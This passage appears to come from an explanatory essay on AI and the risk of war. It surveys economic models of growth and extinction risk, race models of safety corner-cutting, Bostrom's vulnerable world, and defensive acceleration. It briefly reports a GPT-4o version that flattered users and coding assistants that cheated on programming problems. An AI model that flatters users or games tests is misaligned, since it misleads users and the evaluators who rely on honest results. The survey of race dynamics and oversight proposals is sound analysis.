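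Evidence from oil states is mixed. Michael Ross (2001) found that countries with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011), who followed individual countries over time, found no such effect. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Jeff Colgan (2010) found that oil states were especially likely to start conflicts when they had revolutionary governments. This suggests that income that does not depend on citizens gives aggressive leaders more freedom but does not make every leader aggressive. In Jackson and Morelli's terms, a ruler who owned the machines could also keep more of what they conquered.

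People without work could also turn to demagogues, as Gubrud feared. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, he predicted that molecular machines would freeze existing inequality in place, and that "surplus" people in harsher states might face deportation or genocide. He linked this to war between states, arguing that chaos at home brings intemperate leaders to power.

Germany in the early 1930s fits that sequence, but the United States and Sweden went through the same depression and elected reformers who kept democracy. *Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2016) studied elections in 20 advanced economies since 1870 and found that far-right parties increased their vote by about 30 per cent on average after a financial crisis. It found no similar rise after ordinary recessions, or after severe slumps that did not begin in the financial system. So mass unemployment may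 not be enough to bring demagogues to power, though none of these slumps left people expecting never to work again.

Bostrom and colleagues argue that the gains should be shared widely. Everyone alive would bear some of the risk from superintelligence, including people who had never heard of it, so fairness requires that everyone receive some of the benefit. Sharing would also cost relatively little if the economy grew enough. In their example, 5 per cent of world output could give every person $40,000 a year, but the economy would have to be 50 to 75 times as large as in 2017, or about six doublings. If output rose only sixfold, the same income would take about 40 per cent of it, even on the more favourable measure of world output, which adjusts for price differences between countries.

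They also argue that agreeing to share is a form of insurance, because nobody yet knows who will win. If every doubling of wealth is worth the same, as Drexler assumes, an even chance of ending up with 90 per cent or 10 per cent of the total is worth only as much as a guaranteed 30 per cent, so both sides should prefer an equal split. But a side that thought it had a 90 per cent chance of winning would value the gamble at about 72 per cent and refuse an equal split. The best time for such an agreement is therefore before anybody has a clear lead.

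Bostrom and colleagues apply the same reasoning to power, since most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10 per cent chance of controlling ten lives. Power matters here because a guaranteed income gives people a reason to value peace but no way to keep it. If they don't work or fight and cannot vote, the government that pays them can ignore their views about war.

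### How much a richer society will pay for safety

Wealth might also reduce danger because, as MacAskill and Moorhouse noted, people with more to lose will give up more to avoid a catastrophe. Two economic models estimate this effect. Both depend on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer, which economists describe with a number, γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption is worth the same. When γ is above 1, each doubling is worth less than the last, and even limitless consumption has a finite value.

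Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considered a society that can use AI to grow by 10 per cent a year but runs a 1 per cent risk of extinction in every year that it does so. It has to decide when to stop. If growth is g, the yearly risk is δ, consumption is c and the value of living at that level is u(c), the best moment comes when

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g / δ.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years' worth of consumption, which Jones puts at about 6 today. The right side is 10, so the society should use AI until it is rich enough for this value to reach 10. How long that takes depends on γ.

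| | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Years before stopping | 40 | About 4.5 |
| Rise in consumption | 55-fold | 1.6-fold |
| Chance of surviving | 67% | 96% |

So a fairly small change in people's taste for consumption separates a society that accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction from one that accepts a 4 per cent chance. If the yearly risk were 2 per cent, the right side would fall to 5, and neither society would start. Jones also notes that people would accept more risk if AI could greatly lengthen their lives, because they would be trading one danger of death against another.

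In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell let society choose how much to spend on safety instead of only when to stop. In a simple version of their model, A is the level of technology and x is the share of possible consumption that people keep after paying for safety, so they consume A × x. The yearly risk of catastrophe is proportional to A^α × x^β, so better technology raises the risk and giving up consumption lowers it.

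When γ is above 1, a society that balances the value of more consumption against the value of survival ends up with a risk roughly proportional to A^−k, where

k = (β − α)(γ − 1) / (β + γ − 1).

The risk therefore falls as technology improves only if β is larger than α. This means that people who give up consumption must be able to reduce the risk faster than new technology increases it.

If, for illustration, α is 1 and β and γ are both 2, then k is one-third. A thousandfold improvement in technology then makes people ten times richer and cuts the yearly risk to a tenth of its former level, because they spend nearly all of the new wealth on safety. Faster growth also lowers the total risk, because the society reaches the safer period sooner. If the risk starts at 0.1 per cent a year, the total over all future time is about 14 per cent when technology improves by 2 per cent a year, and about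 7 per cent when it improves by 4 per cent a year.

Some evidence suggests that people behave this way. Richer countries spend more to prevent a death on the roads or at work, and the US Department of Transportation values each death prevented at more than $13 million. Rich countries have also cleaned up the smoke in their own cities. They have been much slower to cut carbon dioxide, because each country pays for its own cuts while the benefit goes to the whole world. Similarly, a country that acts to reduce the danger of a great war bears the burden of its own efforts, while the whole world benefits.

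Each model has a single decision-maker for all of humanity, which is a serious limitation when the danger is war. Aschenbrenner and Trammell accept that faster growth can raise the total risk if policy fails badly enough or if speed is itself dangerous. In a race between states, both could happen. A frightened rich country might also buy safety by building a missile shield, which would make its rival less safe. And states would become more cautious once they were rich, after the years of racing to get there.

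### Which of these rest on past wars

The table ranks the four features by how much evidence connects them with war.

| Rank | Feature | What past conflicts show | What is conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Who bears the cost of war | Democracies have rarely fought each other, for reasons still in dispute | Voters will object less when robots fight |
| 2 | How concentrated power is | Dictators whom nobody can remove start more conflicts | AI will let a few people rule without help |
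| 3 | Who gets the gains | Oil money seems to have made some aggressive governments more dangerous | Governments will neglect people they don't need, and the unemployed will bring warlike leaders to power |
| 4 | How much people will pay for safety | Nothing direct | Richer societies will spend enough to make catastrophe unlikely |

The gap between the top two is small. Weeks's findings support both, and those findings apply to the United States and China more directly than the peace between democracies does. But most of the conflicts in her data were minor, and none involved a government that expected its rival to gain a superintelligence.

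A low-ranked feature may still matter a lot. If machines could replace workers, soldiers and officials within a few years, the way the gains were shared might largely determine who kept any power, and the record of earlier autocracies would be a poor guide. A government that wanted to prepare could still act on the better evidence first, by ensuring that no one could start a war alone and that no single company or ministry controlled the strongest AI.

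## Which features of the world order tip the balance?

Giving several companies or ministries access to the strongest AI guards against a coup, but it may also start a race among them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of what makes such a race dangerous. The model was designed with AI in mind, but it applies to any technology that greatly rewards whoever finishes first.

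### A race in which caution costs speed

Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and μ. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the machine first. If the winner chose safety s, the machine works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

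A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, but thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

The number μ determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping all precautions adds at most 1 to a team's score. If μ is 10, that seldom makes up for a lack of skill, but if μ is 0.5, a reckless team with little skill can beat a careful, highly skilled one.

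Suppose team A has a capability of 1.4 and team B has 1.0, both know this, and enmity is 0.5. A chooses a safety level of 0.8 and B chooses 0.4. Both then score 0.6, and A wins because the model gives ties to the more capable team. The chance of disaster is 20 per cent. B could win by being slightly less careful, but its machine would then have just under a 40 per cent chance of working. Letting A win is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 to B, so B has no reason to lower its safety. If enmity is 1, B gets nothing from A's success and drops all precautions. A then has to cut its safety to 0.4 to win, and the chance of disaster rises to 60 per cent.

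The table gives the average chance of disaster over all the capabilities the teams might have, calculated with the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| Race | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams instead of two | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Enmity of 0.5 instead of 1 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
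| Skill matters more (μ = 4) | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| Skill matters less (μ = 1) | 50% | 67% | 67% |

Lower enmity and a greater role for skill never make the race more dangerous. Adding teams usually makes it more dangerous, except when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom beats many others. With μ at 6 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from about 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

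Surprisingly, knowing about rivals' capabilities can increase the risk. With enmity at 1, a team with a capability of 1.4 that knows nothing about its only rival chooses a safety level of 0.7. If it learns that the rival is close behind at 1.0, it cuts its safety to 0.4. If it learns that the rival is far behind at 0.2, it can choose complete safety. When enmity is high, the harm from discovering a close rival outweighs, on average, the benefit from discovering a distant one. When enmity and μ are both low, the result can reverse. With two teams, enmity at 0.5 and μ at 1, the risk is 42 per cent if both capabilities are public and 56 per cent if each team knows only its own.

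Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams and building trust between them. They admit that keeping capabilities secret, which is sometimes safer in their model, makes trust harder to build. That result counts against Sarah Kreps's view that rivals are safer when they can see one another's progress.

### When knowing more helps

The 2013 model assumes that the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. A state whose score is higher by d wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−md)), where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and m measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 per cent chance of winning when m is 1, 77 per cent when m is 6 and 98 per cent when m is 20.

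If luck plays a large part, a state gains little by cutting corners, so it takes more care. In the high-enmity case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above about 6. They expect small leads to be more decisive when states are improving a familiar technology than when nobody knows which approach will work. They also find that the race is more dangerous if the loser's tests can cause a disaster too, because each side's own caution then protects it less.

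Cold War cases illustrate the model. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were producing missiles like sausages, hoping the United States would give up the race. The Americans could not check his claim and built faster, and by 1961 they had 40 long-range missiles to the Soviet Union's four. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. These cases are weak evidence for the model because they concern how fast states built weapons and provide little information about precautions. South Africa's neighbours also had little means of racing.

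Enmity also changes the effect of a wide gap between rivals. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a moderately hostile state that is behind will not use a risky technology unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that the same line of research found a wider gap safer when enmity is low but more dangerous when it is high.

In all these models of information, a state chooses its level of care once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed at any moment and react to each other. Safety research advances at a fixed rate g, as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Whenever the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and λ the danger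 of racing, expressed as a constant yearly rate of disaster. Then:

- if λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), no lasting slowdown holds;
- if λ is between that and (1 − g)α, the firms may either race or keep pace with safety research;
- if λ is above (1 − g)α, racing no longer pays against a rival that always races, and a joint slowdown can hold.

Suppose α is 40 per cent a year, β is 20 per cent, and safety research moves half as fast as the firms' top speed. The firms would then race whenever the danger was below 10 per cent a year. If safety research moved three-quarters as fast, that limit would fall to 5 per cent. These figures are alarming because the firms count only their own lost profits. A firm that also counted the public's losses would slow down at a lower level of danger.

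Openness helps in this model because a firm that sees its rival speed up can respond, and the rival knows it. If a firm can hide its best systems for a while, it can build a lead before the other reacts. In the middle range, a slowdown may then hold only if systems can't stay hidden for long. Finding out quickly whether a rival has broken its word helps here, whereas the danger in the 2013 model comes from learning that a rival is close behind.

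*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can never restart once they stop, each of which suspects that the other may be a fanatic who will never stop. If trust is low, both race until disaster strikes. If trust is middling, detecting a rival's stop somewhat faster can do harm, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first. Very fast detection removes this problem. Partial transparency between the United States and China could therefore be worse than either more or less transparency.

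### Is competition already weakening care?

At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if all his competitors joined it. Fudenberg and Koh quote his answer, "I think so", and report that Amodei agreed. So at least two leading developers say they are moving faster than they would like.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy adviser, argued in the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues that competition was already leading companies to cut corners. Outside experts got a few days to a few weeks to test a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies that let them relax their safeguards if competitors did. Their security was also years away from stopping skilled government hackers, although they expected to build extremely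 capable systems much sooner.

Brundage grants that testing got faster partly because companies got better at it. But he argues that if this were the whole explanation, they would have fixed more of the obvious faults before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and widely sold coding assistants cheated on programming problems. These cases are good evidence that companies released faulty products but weaker evidence that competition was the cause, since a company without rivals might also have missed the faults or judged them minor.

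*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers some evidence about motives. It analysed the choices of 338 people who played a race in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half, but unsafe choices raised the chance of a setback if the player won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Raising the maximum from 60 to 90 per cent made no significant difference to how people played, and neither did their general taste for risk. Players chose the unsafe option more often after their opponent had done so, and tended to choose it more when they were behind.

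Fernández Domingos and Han planned to test the effects of risk and looked for the effects of rivalry only afterwards. The finding about falling behind was statistically significant in only one of their two fullest analyses. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas a careless AI developer endangers everybody.

Brundage worries more about armies competing in the same way. In 2010, automated trading programs reacted to one another and briefly crashed the American stock market. He fears a "flash war", in which automated weapons likewise react to one another before anyone understands what is happening. He wants common safety standards, checks on compliance, and penalties such as cutting off the supply of chips. The United States and China have some reason to agree, because neither would benefit if the other lost control of its AI or let terrorists steal it.

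### Technologies the present order could not survive

Nick Bostrom considers dangers that would remain even if the leading developers were careful. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks nobody can be confident that the urn contains no black ball, though he doesn't claim to know that it contains one.

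By destruction he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a halving of world output for more than a decade. He describes four kinds of black ball:

| Danger | Who would cause the disaster | Bostrom's illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Easy mass destruction | A few people who want it | Nuclear bombs that anyone could make at home |
| Rewards for striking first | Powerful states | Nuclear arsenals that could not survive a surprise attack |
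| Many small harms | Millions of people, each doing a little damage | A climate far more sensitive to carbon dioxide |
| Hidden danger | Researchers unaware of the risk | A bomb test that sets fire to the atmosphere |

Rewards for striking first would destroy crisis stability, as Gubrud feared molecular machines would.

These technologies would be so dangerous because of what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. Governments cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns. The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when each gains by refusing. And people's motives vary so widely that a few would cause mass death even if they suffered greatly for it. If one person in a million were like that, there would be about 8,000 such people, and police who stopped 99.9 per cent of them would still miss eight.

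### Weapons for small groups

Fearon also worries about such people. The editors of the collection by Kreps and colleagues summarise his chapter as saying that the main threat from AGI is cheap weapons of mass destruction and mass subversion, more than war between great powers. But Fearon himself calls this his guess, and he is only "slightly less concerned" about states using chemical, biological or radiological weapons than about small groups and laboratory accidents.

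States have reasons not to use biological or chemical weapons, since an enemy can retaliate in kind and a disease may spread to the attacker's own people. A group that wants to kill indiscriminately, and that nobody can find, has neither reason. So far such groups have lacked the skill. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin in the 1990s failed. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people rather than thousands.

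Fearon notes that making a weapon in a laboratory is easier than producing and delivering it on a large scale. A highly infectious germ would remove much of that difficulty because it spreads by itself. Experts disagree about whether anyone could design one that would cause a pandemic. AI might also help to design vaccines against such a germ. Small groups could also cause a war between states if a government blamed a rival for an outbreak of unknown origin.

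### Preventive policing and the risk of tyranny

Bostrom suggests two main ways out of the semi-anarchic condition. Preventive policing would stop individuals before they could act, and global governance would stop states from attacking one another or refusing to cooperate. Neither is enough alone. For example, perfect police forces in two rival countries would not keep those countries from fighting. In an extreme form of preventive policing, he imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones. Software would scan the recordings for forbidden work and alert human officers.

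He recognises that such a system could help a despot rule, and that a world government might oppress everyone. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that a world tyranny could last much longer than past ones, because its subjects would have no freer country to compare it with or flee to. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), the scientist Michael Nielsen expects surveillance to increase risk unless people design it very carefully.

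The objection is strongest against watching everybody, but some forms of prevention need much less power. For example, many companies that make DNA to order check whether customers are asking for parts of dangerous viruses. A government could require every supplier to do this without recording anyone's conversations. These checks would not stop a group that could make its own DNA, but they would make it harder for most people who might try to build a dangerous virus.

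### Building the defences first

Another approach is to change the order in which technologies arrive. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", or slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from other technologies. Nielsen thinks Bostrom was too quick to dismiss bans just because they are imperfect, since door locks are useful even though they don't stop a determined burglar.

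Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain network, developed a similar idea in *My Techno-Optimism* (2023). He calls it defensive acceleration, or d/acc, and wants faster work on things like secure software and protection against disease. He hopes that people who can protect themselves won't need a powerful ruler to do it, which makes his plan a partial answer to the fear of tyranny.

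Protection against disease is the best example. Suppose each infected person would pass a new disease to three others. If air filters and ultraviolet lamps prevent half of those infections, and a vaccine protects half the population, each case leads to only 3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 new ones, and the outbreak dies out. These measures work whether the germ came from a terrorist, a laboratory accident or an animal. A country that installs air filters also gives its neighbours no reason to arm.

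Few technologies are so clearly defensive. Nielsen points out that missiles built to survive a first strike discourage an attack, but can also destroy another country's cities. A brain implant might help people keep up with AI, or give a company or government influence over its users. Even a vaccine can help an attacker. If a country secretly vaccinated its own people and then released the disease, it would avoid one of the dangers that Fearon says keep states from using biological weapons. Sharing the vaccine with other countries removes that advantage.

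Opinions about what counts as defensive also change. In 2002 Bostrom wanted superintelligence early, partly because it could help build defences against dangerous nanotechnology. Nielsen objects that superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped attackers more than defenders, and suspects few people would now call work on it defensive. Bostrom also wrote that a technology that helps attack and defence equally is an advantage if responsible countries develop it. Since every government considers itself responsible, rivals could all use that rule to justify a race.

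Buterin has since added a fallback in case defences do not keep up with AI. In a January 2025 essay, he suggested building the means to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. In one version, the largest AI machines would need weekly permission from several international bodies to keep running. Governments would have to trust those bodies with the power to stop their own AI projects as well as their rivals'.
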